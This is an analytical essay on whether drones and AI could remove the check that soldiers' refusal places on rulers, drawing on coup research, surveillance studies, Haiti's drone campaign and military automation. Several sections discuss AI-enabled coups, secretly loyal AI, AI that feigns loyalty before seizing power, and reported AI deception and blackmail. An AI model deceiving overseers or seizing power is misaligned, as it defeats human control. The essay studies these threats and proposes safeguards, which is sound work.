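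Men sometimes obey orders to kill even when they could refuse without punishment. In July 1942 Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of mostly middle-aged policemen from Hamburg, was ordered to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Its commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning writes that only about a dozen of the nearly 500 men stepped forward at once. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. More men dropped out once the shooting started, and their officers did not punish them, but Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of those ordered to shoot carried on. He attributes much of this to conformity, since a man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and risked their contempt. The soldiers in Petrograd had also watched one another, but there it led them to join a mutiny.

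## The argument that automated force removes the last check

Soldiers and police have often carried out terrible orders, but a ruler who depends on them can never be sure that they will. Since at least 2008, writers have argued that machines could give him that assurance. That year the engineer Vinay Gupta published the essay *The Second Amendment in Iraq, Combat Robotics, and the Future of Human Liberty*. Belshaw quotes its central passage in *Your liberty will not survive combat drones*. Gupta expected combat robots to let governments defeat insurgencies abroad, and very similar technology to let them control their own people. He also predicted that foreigners who could no longer fight American forces in the field would attack American civilians instead.

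By then, Iraqi insurgents had spent five years fighting the American army with rifles and home-made bombs, so light weapons still seemed able to frustrate a great power. Gupta thought robots would end that ability. His prediction about foreign wars has not come true so far. The United States flew armed drones over Afghanistan for almost twenty years, and the Taliban still won. But those drones needed human pilots and were far too few to watch every village.

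### From combat robots to AI-enabled coups

According to *Near-Term Risk*, an online summary, the novelist Daniel Suarez warned in a 2013 TED talk that drones able to kill without a human decision would let a few people concentrate power. He thought this would upset the balance between the branches of a government and between a government and its people.

The economist Noah Smith made a historical version of this argument in a 2014 Quartz essay, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. In his account, mounted noblemen with lifelong training ruled the battlefield until a farmer with a gun and two weeks' practice could shoot one off his horse. For centuries afterwards, winning wars depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people. Tanks and bombers could destroy infantry, but they cost so much that guerrillas with cheap rifles could still make a long war unaffordable. Smith expected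 this "Age of the Gun" to end when autonomous drones became cheaper than infantry at any scale.

The history is shaky, since Flemish townsmen on foot beat French knights at Courtrai in 1302, before handguns mattered, and infantry with muskets later served absolute monarchs all over Europe. Even so, Smith's forecast depends only on the weaker claim that rulers have so far had to rely on large numbers of people.

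Smith's main addition was that robots could make a tyranny last longer. He wrote that Stalin and Mao still had to win hearts and minds, and that their regimes eventually became less horrible, whereas a tyranny enforced by robots would be "robust to shifts in popular opinion". Stalin and Mao both died in office and their successors reformed the system, so the human check was very slow, but even a slow check matters a great deal to people who would otherwise have none. Smith also worried that if robots took most people's jobs and a government had to tax the rich to support everyone else, rich people with their own robot armies could refuse to pay.

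In *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Heather Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, looks at the ruler's own supporters instead of his armed opponents. She draws on a theory from the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, which holds that leaders survive by giving money, status and other favours to a "winning coalition", the people whose support they need. Roff argues that a ruler with reliable armed machines could frighten these people into supporting him instead of rewarding them.

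She anticipated the objection that every government relies on institutions whose members always want something. She accepted that this was true of the past but answered that "we have never yet seen a system of oppression like this". The lack of a precedent doesn't help her argument much, because it also means nobody knows whether such a system would work. Roff was suitably cautious, and thought a ruler's survival would depend on his technology and on whether he had oil money or foreign aid.

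These early versions all involve somebody who wants to dominate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments without anyone planning it. In this view, states have served their citizens tolerably well partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI to keep up with rival countries, save money and get administrators that don't take bribes or build up independent power. Each step might improve public services while making the state depend a little less on its people. The paper compares the result to oil-rich states, which can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need.

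Three months later, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, described a much faster route. It argues that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader, or secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. A small group might also have sole access to AI that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Secret loyalty departs most from the older argument, because the usurper would not need to hold public office. A company's chief executive could have AI engineers hide an allegiance in each new generation of systems, until some controlled weapons.

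Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, brought the argument to a much wider public in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. He worries most about China's government, but he also worries about democracies, because AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around the safeguards that stop it turning its forces on its own people. In remarks summarised in The Defense Post's *AI Could Put Drone Armies in the Hands of a Single Leader*, he again warned that one leader might direct an enormous network of weapons.

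Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate AI. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses the company of exaggerating risks to win rules that would hurt makers of open models, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused it of fearmongering. The company's interest is a reason to check Amodei's claims about how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to dismiss his argument about drone armies, which others were making more than a decade before Anthropic existed.

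*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose, is more sceptical of the role of armed citizens. Von Knebel finds little correlation between a heavily armed citizenry and democracy, and doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites shared power. The review gives more weight to elites' need for mass armies and educated workers. Automation could reduce both needs, so democracy might weaken even if privately owned guns had never protected it.

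Von Knebel may underrate the fear of revolt, because the review concentrates on changes that rulers led and leaves revolutions aside. Even some of those rulers feared revolt. Von Knebel quotes Earl Grey, the British prime minister who widened the vote in 1832, as saying that he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But a government can fear crowds, strikes and mutinies without worrying much about how many people own guns.

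### Finding the people who resist

Automated force could help a ruler find the people who mean to resist him, replace the people who might refuse to attack them, and carry out each act of repression with fewer resources. A government could achieve any of these without the others.

Finding resisters used to take many people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 and perhaps 180,000 informers, in a country of some 16 million. Amodei argues that a powerful AI could read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It might then list everyone who disagreed with the government, including those who had never said so openly, and detect disloyal groups as they formed. Kulveit and colleagues think that a state with advanced enough AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put any pressure on the government.

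This would weaken an armed citizenry where it is most vulnerable, in its need to organise. If the police can arrest the first few organisers, millions of rifles may go unused.

Because resisters are rare, however, even a small error rate is a problem for the ruler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people in a country of 10 million would join a rising, and that a system judges 99 per cent of both resisters and non-resisters correctly. It finds 9,900 of the resisters, but it also flags 99,900 people who would never have joined, about ten for each resister it finds. A ruler who arrests everyone flagged will make new enemies among their families, but one who only watches them more closely does himself much less harm and can use what he learns to correct the list.

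Identifying resisters is also of little use to a government if nobody is willing to act against them. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition, but about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. The security forces stationed there let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that security forces restrain a government in two ways. If a government does too much harm to its own forces, or to the part of the population they come from, the forces might overthrow it or stand by while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Amodei thinks such refusals limit today's autocracies, because people are often unwilling to be as cruel as a ruler wants, and he expects AI to remove that limit.

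Forethought describes how automated force might enable a coup in a democracy. Tension with a foreign rival leads the armed forces to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders, and everyone is in a hurry. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which should prevail when the two conflict. Some of the robots will then carry out an illegal order. This scenario is easier to believe than a plot because nobody has to be planning a coup when the robots arrive.

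Many people would object that human soldiers can't be relied on to show restraint. Soldiers have raped, looted and tortured without orders, and frightened soldiers shoot people who are no threat. A machine doesn't feel lust or boredom, and it doesn't panic. Roff mentions scholars who expect autonomous weapons to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because the weapons could distinguish fighters from civilians more reliably and would not need to protect themselves.

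Machines may behave better than soldiers in ordinary war, but a machine that strictly follows its rules is only as humane as those rules, and a tyrant would write them. In most massacres, replacing the killers with machines would have made little difference to the victims. At Józefów, a few policemen dropped out of shooting the village's Jews, but enough others were willing to carry out the massacre. Machines would have made a large difference in Petrograd in 1917 and Tehran in 1979, where mutinies ended the regime. Automated force might therefore remove the rare refusal that brings down a tyranny, even if it improved everyday conduct.

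### Making each act of repression cheaper

Repression requires a ruler to pay wages, buy equipment, and accept casualties and public anger. In the deterrence model from the first section, slightly reducing these burdens hardly affects someone's decision whether to seize power.

A ruler's losses from using force matter much more for the small steps that the model leaves out. Suppose a ruler gains 1 from breaking up a minor protest but loses 2 through overtime and bad publicity. He leaves the protest alone. If drones cut the loss to 0.5, he has a net gain of 0.5 each time and may break up hundreds of protests a year. Forethought makes a similar point about law enforcement. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce every minor rule against his opponents.

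An unsigned reader's comment on Roff's article adds that robots could suppress protests without creating martyrs. Police officers sometimes shoot because they fear for their lives. Nobody's life depends on a robot's safety, so its operators can let the crowd hit it and respond with less force. Protesters would benefit because fewer people would die. An unpopular government would also benefit, because deaths on the street often bring out larger crowds and trouble the consciences of the police.

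The purchase price may not be the obstacle to Amodei's idea of a drone for every citizen. If each drone cost $1,000, an invented figure, one for each of America's 342 million people would cost $342 billion, less than half of what the country spends on its armed forces in a year. But small battery-powered drones usually fly for less than an hour, so watching everyone around the clock would take many drones per person and a vast charging network. A ruler would do better to follow only the few thousand people who organise others.

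### Why partial automation may be enough

A usurper doesn't need to replace the whole army. That is a reply to any critic of Roff who accepts all this but objects that no government is close to doing so. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, where the plotters could keep other units from stepping in. An automated force large enough to hold the capital, the broadcasters and the main barracks might give everyone else a reason to wait and see.

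Machines that still need operators could also help a tyrant. The reader who commented on Roff's article imagined riot-control robots steered from a distance. They would need fewer operators than there are riot police today, and supervisors could use digital records to see exactly what each operator did. The operators would work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of loyal armed guards could control them. An operator could still refuse an order, but he would be alone at a desk, without armed comrades who might join him.

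A seizure of power can become much more likely to succeed when it needs fewer people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it needs 20 commanders, that each will obey with probability 0.95, and that one refusal is enough to ruin the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If automation cuts the number needed to 3, the chance rises to about 86 per cent. The table shows the results of using the corresponding chances of failure in the deterrence model, with a gain from success of 100, a loss from failure of 200 and a cost of fighting of 10.

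| Commanders needed | Chance that all obey | Ruler's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | −102 |
| 10 | 60% | −30 |
| 7 | 70% | just below 0 |
| 6 | 74% | +11 |
| 3 | 86% | +47 |
| 1 | 95% | +75 |

In this example each commander is as loyal as before, but the ruler goes from a large expected loss to a large expected gain. Cutting the number of commanders from 20 to 10 doesn't change his decision, but cutting it from 7 to 6 does. An observer might therefore see automation have no political effect for years and then a sudden one.

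Technology for finding resisters could also weaken the soldiers' check, even without automated weapons, if the ruler used it on his commanders. If he kept 20 commanders but used AI to identify and replace the doubtful ones, so that each obeyed with probability 0.99, the chance that all obeyed would be 82 per cent and his expected result would be +35.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The illustration's most serious fault is that it treats refusals as independent. Commanders talk to one another, judge the same order and watch what the others do. At the extreme, if all 20 always acted alike, the chance that they obeyed would be 95 per cent however many there were, and the ruler would gain nothing by replacing 17 of them.

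Real commanders fall in between. Suppose that one order in five looks so plainly illegal that each commander obeys it with probability 0.8, and the other four with probability 0.9875. The average is still 0.95, but all 20 commanders now obey about 62 per cent of the time, and all 3 about 87 per cent. The ruler's expected result is −23 with 20 commanders and +52 with 3. Automation still changes his decision, though the gap between the two results is half as large as before.

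The illustration also assumes that a single refusal ruins the plan. Usually a ruler can dismiss one reluctant general and carry on, as China's leaders did in 1989. On the other hand, one refusal can set off many more, and a ruler who needs only three commanders can choose relatives and old friends, who are probably more likely to obey than three commanders picked at random.

Depending on a few people also endangers the ruler, because each of them becomes harder to replace. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected Rome's emperors, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. The operators of a drone army could likewise demand a larger share of the spoils or take power themselves. Forethought answers that a ruler with capable enough AI could later replace even these allies. That may eventually be true, but he would first have to survive the period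 when they could still remove him.

### Technicians, suppliers and electricity

A ruler who needs fewer soldiers may need more people in other jobs. In about 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. Very few of them flew it, and the rest maintained the aircraft, ran the communications links and studied the pictures. Newer and smaller drones need far fewer people each, but people still have to make batteries and chips, repair broken parts and keep the power on.

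The people who maintain and supply an automated force can also refuse to cooperate. A mutiny by air force technicians brought about the final collapse of Iran's monarchy in February 1979, after striking oil workers had cut off much of the government's income. A foreign supplier can stop sending parts or software updates. The claim that automated force removes the last check on a ruler is therefore too strong if it means that automating force alone is enough, because a general strike could still stop a government that had automated its army but not its economy.

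But technicians are a weaker check than soldiers, because their refusal takes longer to have an effect. A soldier who refuses to fire can save the crowd in front of him. A technician who stops work grounds a drone only when it next needs repair, and a coup may be over in a day. A government can also stockpile spare parts. And the technician never has to look at the people the drone attacks, so he may not feel that the decision is his.

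Forethought argues that AI could eventually do these jobs as well, which would make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less to fear if its citizens stop working. Both arguments depend on robots that can do most physical work, including mining and repairs, not just software that can plan it. Until such robots exist, workers keep some power to constrain the state by refusing to work, even if machines have replaced its soldiers.

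### Machines that fail, change hands or disobey

Another objection is that no sensible ruler would trust his life to such machines. Software has bugs, enemies can jam radio links, and hackers can break in. Unlike one soldier's cowardice, a single flaw could disable a whole force at once, because identical machines tend to share weaknesses.

In the deterrence model, the risk that an automated force fails completely would deter a ruler only if it were above 30 per cent. At 5 per cent, his expected result is +75, much better than with 20 human commanders who decide independently. Early systems might be unreliable enough to deter him in a crowded city where people are actively trying to confuse them, though nobody has seen one tried in a coup.

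Hacking may also help a usurper as much as it hinders one. Forethought describes a president who is one of very few people with access to the best AI for cyberattacks. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks the army's robots, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law. The danger is greater if the same AI project designed most of the robots and reused its software, because a few flaws would then make them all vulnerable. In such a case the hacker doesn't need any commanders, and soldiers who have handed their work to machines can't stop him.

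Amodei's essay is weak support for the claim that AI would obey, because he also argues in it that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control. He says that researchers have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating, and that training such systems is more like growing something than building it. If he is right, a tyrant could not count on being able to build a loyal automated army. Forethought suggests that a coup using AI systems that only pretend to be loyal might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

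Disobedient AI is a poor substitute for a soldier with a conscience. The more monstrous an order is, the more likely soldiers are to refuse it, whereas a machine can malfunction during a rescue as well as a massacre. Unreliable machines may make a ruler more cautious, but they pose the same threat to a lawful government and offer its citizens no particular protection.

### Whether citizens or soldiers lose more

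Gupta and Smith both presented the end of the gun as a loss for armed citizens, and Smith told members of the National Rifle Association that they should be worried. But armed citizens already couldn't defeat a united modern army, so automating that army hardly changes their position.

Automated force changes more if private arms deter repression by threatening the government with losses. Smith's strongest point is that infantry deterred richer opponents by making wars expensive and deadly. Shooting down a cheap drone does not deprive the government of a trained man or leave comrades and family in mourning, as shooting a soldier does. French's argument that citizens need only threaten enough losses to deter tyranny is much weaker if nobody on the government's side is in danger. Rebels would have to attack other targets, such as power stations, data centres or the people who give the orders.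 Such attacks would also hurt civilians and make it easier for the government to call the rebels terrorists.

The largest loss from automating force is the chance that soldiers will defect. Armed citizens can contribute to a mutiny only if there are soldiers to mutiny. Unarmed movements depend on soldiers at least as much, because a crowd cannot persuade a drone to change sides. Automation could therefore weaken peaceful protest more than it weakens armed revolt.

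Von Knebel argues that the old bargain of votes for military service would also become obsolete if drones did most of the fighting, although the review doubts that drones will entirely replace soldiers in the near term. Some researchers expect fully autonomous weapons to reach rebels and other private groups within about twenty years. That would count against the rest of the argument, because governments might again have reason to keep their people content, but terrorists and criminals would have the same weapons.

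### Substitutes for a soldier's refusal

If the danger is that too few people have to agree before a government uses force, one remedy is to require more people to agree. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee these weapons. Forethought proposes two designs. In one, each officer could control only a small group of machines, so a general would still need many subordinates to cooperate. In the other, a large group of machines could act together only after several people had approved its orders. Bigger decisions would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful ones.

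In the commanders example, the first remedy restores the missing commanders. If seven people must approve an order and each does so with probability 0.95, the ruler again holds off. This calculation has the same weakness as before, because he may appoint all seven. Requiring approval from people he can't dismiss, such as judges or opposition leaders, would be a much stronger check. It would also be slower, and armed forces that expect to fight machines at machine speed will resist any rule that makes them wait. Requiring approval for each new mission instead of each shot would reduce the delay.

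Another proposal, from Forethought, is for developers to train military AI to obey the law and refuse unlawful orders, even when a commander insists they are legal. Independent teams would test it beforehand in a wide range of situations. Such a system could be more dependable than a conscript, who may obey for fear of being shot. But it would have trouble in the cases that matter most. In a constitutional crisis, two people may each claim to be the lawful president, and the system may have only the information its operators give it. People may also be reluctant to let a weapon overrule an elected leader. And whoever trains the system decides what it treats as lawful, which gives its makers a great deal of power.

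A simpler rule would bar autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Under the version that Forethought tentatively suggests, governments could use them abroad and against foreign invaders or hostile AI at home, but only human soldiers could put down an uprising by citizens. Soldiers could then still choose whether to obey in the situation where that choice has mattered most. A lawful government could still suppress insurrections, as Washington did in 1794, if enough people were willing to serve. The rule would not cover machines that find and follow people without shooting them. A ruler might also claim that his opponents were foreign agents, as Iran's government did in January 2026.

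To guard against secret loyalties, Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers, so that no single company could turn all of it against them. It recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that runs on simple fixed code and does not depend on the AI's cooperation. Generals may dislike a switch that an enemy could learn to use, and somebody would have to decide who controls it.

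A leader who already controls the government could repeal most of these rules or order engineers to remove them. Forethought replies that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would do so if they already had an obedient army but would not spend years building one. Removing the safeguards would also take time and involve other people, some of whom might refuse or warn the public. The best time to adopt such rules is therefore before the machines are in service, while a government still needs its soldiers.

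## What armed forces and police can automate today

By late 2026, governments had automated finding people much more than attacking them. Software can match faces, read number plates and sort tips faster than detectives can, and some armies use it to recommend targets. But in the best-documented cases of governments using armed drones or robots in their own countries, a person steered the machine and chose when to attack.

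### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that automated surveillance reduces protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They compared almost 3 million Chinese government contracts with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest recorded in a database of news reports. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area.

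It is harder to tell whether these purchases prevented later protests, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. The economists dealt with this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest regardless of what the police have bought. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less. Spending on political control also helped to build an industry, because the companies that won the contracts went on to write more software for commercial customers.

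The news reports will have missed protests that censors kept out of the news, and police who bought cameras may have become stricter in other ways. Cameras didn't prevent the protests against covid restrictions in several Chinese cities in November 2022. Police tracked down participants afterwards, apparently using phone data and video, and called them or went to their homes. The technology probably helped end the protests, but officers still had to make the visits.

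### Surveillance of American gun owners

The FBI uses AI to sort the thousands of tips it receives each week. FBI director Kash Patel claims that AI has stopped several school shootings, according to the Jerusalem Post, but this is hard to check without details of the cases. His deputy, Christopher Raia, says in CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says* that it helps agents identify threats and act on them sooner.

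Some American police departments also use AI to pose as people online. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* describes software from a company called Massive Blue that talks on social media to suspects ranging from violent sex criminals to loosely defined "protesters". The Stasi needed a human informer in every group it wanted to infiltrate, whereas one officer might supervise many of these invented characters. However, an Arizona sheriff's office that had bought the software said in 2025 that it had not yet led to any arrests.

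Software that checks camera footage for guns has had mixed results. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that it spotted six real guns in one school district, but that comparable software near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Security staff there had already cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know this and passed it on. Armed police then handcuffed a 16-year-old boy.

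A government that feared armed resistance would want to know who owns guns. Federal law forbids a national register, but the ATF, which regulates firearms, holds more than 900 million sales records from dealers that have closed. It has scanned most of them and says its staff cannot search them by the buyer's name. Schlangen (2026), in *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete*, argues that the long dispute over these records misses the larger question of whether AI could use other data to work out who owns guns.

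Gun-rights writers fear that automated surveillance of gun owners has begun. Slone (2026), in *AI Surveillance Can Already Build a Gun List*, points to cameras that read number plates. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that federal immigration agents had planned in 2010, before the current AI boom, to have police scan number plates at a California gun show, to compare them with those of cars crossing the border. Charles (2026), in *FBI Director Confirms Biden Administration Spied on Lawful Gun Owners*, describes more recent federal monitoring that apparently relied on the background-check system rather than AI. Slone's *When Artificial Intelligence Starts Watching Gun Owners* (2026) discusses an FBI project called Tyr, but independent reporting has not confirmed that such a project targets gun owners.

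There is good evidence that American agencies could use AI to identify gun owners, but no solid public evidence that they are doing so. A list of owners would name tens of millions of people, so a usurper would still have to find the few who might organise the rest. Software that sorts tips and joins online groups is better suited to finding them than a gun register.

### Police drones and robots

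In 2018 the police in Chula Vista, a city near San Diego, began sending drones ahead of officers to emergency calls. A pilot at headquarters flies the drone and passes on what its camera shows, and sometimes the police decide they don't need to send a car. Many departments have copied the idea. Newer drones can take off from a rooftop dock and fly themselves to the address. But American aviation rules have long required special permission for one pilot to fly several drones at once, so a department that wants more drones in the air generally needs more pilots.

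Federal agencies have used much larger drones to watch protests. In 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, the Department of Homeland Security filmed demonstrations in 15 cities and flew an unarmed Predator over Minneapolis. In June 2025 it flew Predators over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids.

Police in other countries have used drones to disperse crowds. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinians at the Gaza border in 2018. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to farmers marching towards Delhi, some of whom flew kites to tangle the drones' propellers. Operators steered these drones from a safe distance.

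American police first killed someone with a robot in Dallas in July 2016. Micah Johnson had shot dead five police officers and was holding out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, officers attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered the robot towards him and detonated the charge. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers. They controlled the robot remotely, so the killing was not automated, but the robot let them kill Johnson without exposing an officer to his gunfire.

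In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to three to let police kill with remote-controlled robots as a last resort. The board reversed its decision a week later, after public protests. In June of that year, nine of the 12 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, announced their resignations over a plan to put Tasers on drones in schools. Axon suspended the plan.

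State laws on armed police drones differ. Virginia and Maine forbid police to use weaponised drones, though Virginia makes an exception for certain military and space sites. North Dakota bans lethal weapons on police drones, but its 2015 law did not ban tear gas or stun guns, because a police lobbyist had persuaded legislators to narrow it. A 2017 Connecticut bill that would have let police arm drones with lethal weapons failed.

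### Haiti's explosive drones

Haiti's government has gone much further than any American police force. Since 1 March 2025 it has used small explosive drones to attack the gangs that control much of the country. Pilots wearing goggles that show the drone's view steer it until it explodes. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) reports that almost 200 foreign contractors carry out the campaign alongside some Haitian police. The contractors work for Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater. Their task force operates outside the normal oversight of the national police, according to bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*.

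Human Rights Watch counted 1,243 people killed by drone strikes in Haiti by 21 January 2026, including 43 adult civilians and 17 children, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026). More than half of the children died in one attack on a sports centre where a gang was handing out gifts. The roughly 140 strikes killed an average of almost nine people each. Il Post notes that a similar drone in Ukraine usually kills one person, though fighting there is often in empty countryside and Haiti's drones explode in crowded neighbourhoods.

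The number of civilian deaths depends on who counts as a gang member, and the United Nations has estimated that up to half of Haiti's gang members are children. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Human Rights Watch studied seven videos of strikes and saw some armed targets, but none who seemed to pose an imminent threat to life. The UN's human rights chief called the strikes disproportionate and probably unlawful. In Amnesty International's *Haiti*, Americas director Ana Piquer asks the government to explain who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

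The government argues in its defence that Haitians have a right to live free of gang rule, and the gangs' record supports treating that claim as urgent. The Rio Times' *UN Counts 4,595 Killed in Haiti This Year* (2026) reports the UN's count of people killed by armed violence in the first ten months of 2026, which includes those killed by the security forces. But gangs massacred at least 105 people in July and August in the town of Kenscoff alone.

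After a year of strikes, the security forces had not captured a major gang leader. They drove gangs out of the Bel Air and La Saline districts of the capital in 2026, but the gangs gradually returned, according to Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026). Bigger gains came after El Salvador sent about 2,500 troops in the autumn. In early December, a joint force of Haitian police and coast guards, Salvadorans and contractors retook a power plant and the coast guard headquarters in Carrefour, on the edge of the capital, according to ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026). ABC News' *Haitians dare to dream of new life* (2026) reports that residents of some districts can now walk outside without hearing constant gunfire.

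A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that the drones let police take a checkpoint on a mountain near Kenscoff, from which they can watch the traffic towards the capital. But he doubts that the soldiers and police have enough people to hold the ground they have taken.

Haiti's gangs, armed with light weapons, held out against explosive drones for more than a year, so rifles can still make territory hard to govern, at least for a weak state. The gangs used that power to rob, rape and murder residents, which supports critics of private arms more than defenders.

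The campaign hasn't saved much labour. Almost 200 contractors carried out about 13 strikes a month up to January, although some of them probably had other duties. But it did let the government kill without relying on its own police. Like the foreign militiamen who reportedly joined Iran's crackdown, foreign contractors are unlikely to have relatives in the neighbourhoods they attack.

### How many people armies need

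Armies have automated target selection more than police have. Defence contractors sell command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and suggests to soldiers the steps for attacking a target, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described exercises in which a US Army corps using such software needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps might need more people in a real war, when an enemy would try to confuse it.

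Requiring a person to approve each target may not be much of a check. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds reviewing a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They said they did this despite knowing that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, they could have refused any strike, but they seldom had enough time to find a reason to do so.

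Pilots still steer most small attack drones in Ukraine, though some drones can lock on to a target and finish the attack without a radio link. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian troops were using software to coordinate small groups of drones, typically one that scouts and two that carry bombs. People set the target area, and the software then determines when the drones strike. Three people can run such a group, a job that used to take nine.

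Single operators have handled far more machines in demonstrations. In American trials in 2021, one person supervised more than 100 aircraft and ground robots and was overloaded only briefly. In January 2026 China's army broadcast footage of one soldier directing 200 drones launched from several vehicles, according to the trade site DroneXL. Launching 200 drones in a prepared test is much easier than controlling them while an enemy jams their signals. One person also could not examine 200 targets in the time available.

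| Work | People it takes |
|---|---|
| Police drone sent to an emergency call | Usually one pilot per drone, plus any officers who follow |
| Explosive drones in Haiti | Almost 200 contractors for about 13 strikes a month |
| A group of three drones in Ukraine | 3, down from 9 |
| Targeting for a US Army corps, in exercises | About 20, down from roughly 2,000 |
| 200 drones in a Chinese demonstration | 1 |

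These figures leave out most of the people who build, repair and supply the machines.

The Pentagon is now building an organisation for such weapons. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would put the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November says it should start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

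The project is named Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated French knights. Orwell counted the longbow among the democratic weapons, though the archers at Agincourt were fighting for a king. One of the project's first deadlines concerns career fields for robotics specialists, so the command will still need skilled people even as each controls more machines.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

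In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, excluded both uses, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and Amodei refused the day before.

Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without human oversight, though he thought such weapons might one day be important for national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding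 how the armed forces could use a tool they had bought. This is a serious objection, because voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a president.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label usually meant for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal respected the same two limits, but critics said it relied too heavily on existing law to enforce them. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate version of the supply-chain label.

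Anthropic's refusal made public a contract disagreement that might otherwise have stayed private. But the government could still get capable AI, because a competitor was ready to supply it. One supplier's refusal is a strong check only if the other suppliers refuse too.

### Legal limits on automated force

American law restricts who may use force at home more than which machines they may use. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids using the armed forces to enforce the law, whether with rifles or drones, unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The Insurrection Act, for example, lets a president use the army against a rebellion. The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover police, federal border agents or National Guard troops under a governor's command.

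In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the deployment of troops to Los Angeles had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, but an appeals court put his order on hold. That December the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Chicago while a lawsuit continued. A Pentagon directive on helping civilian authorities is stricter than the Act because it does not authorise armed drones for that work, but a defence secretary can rewrite it.

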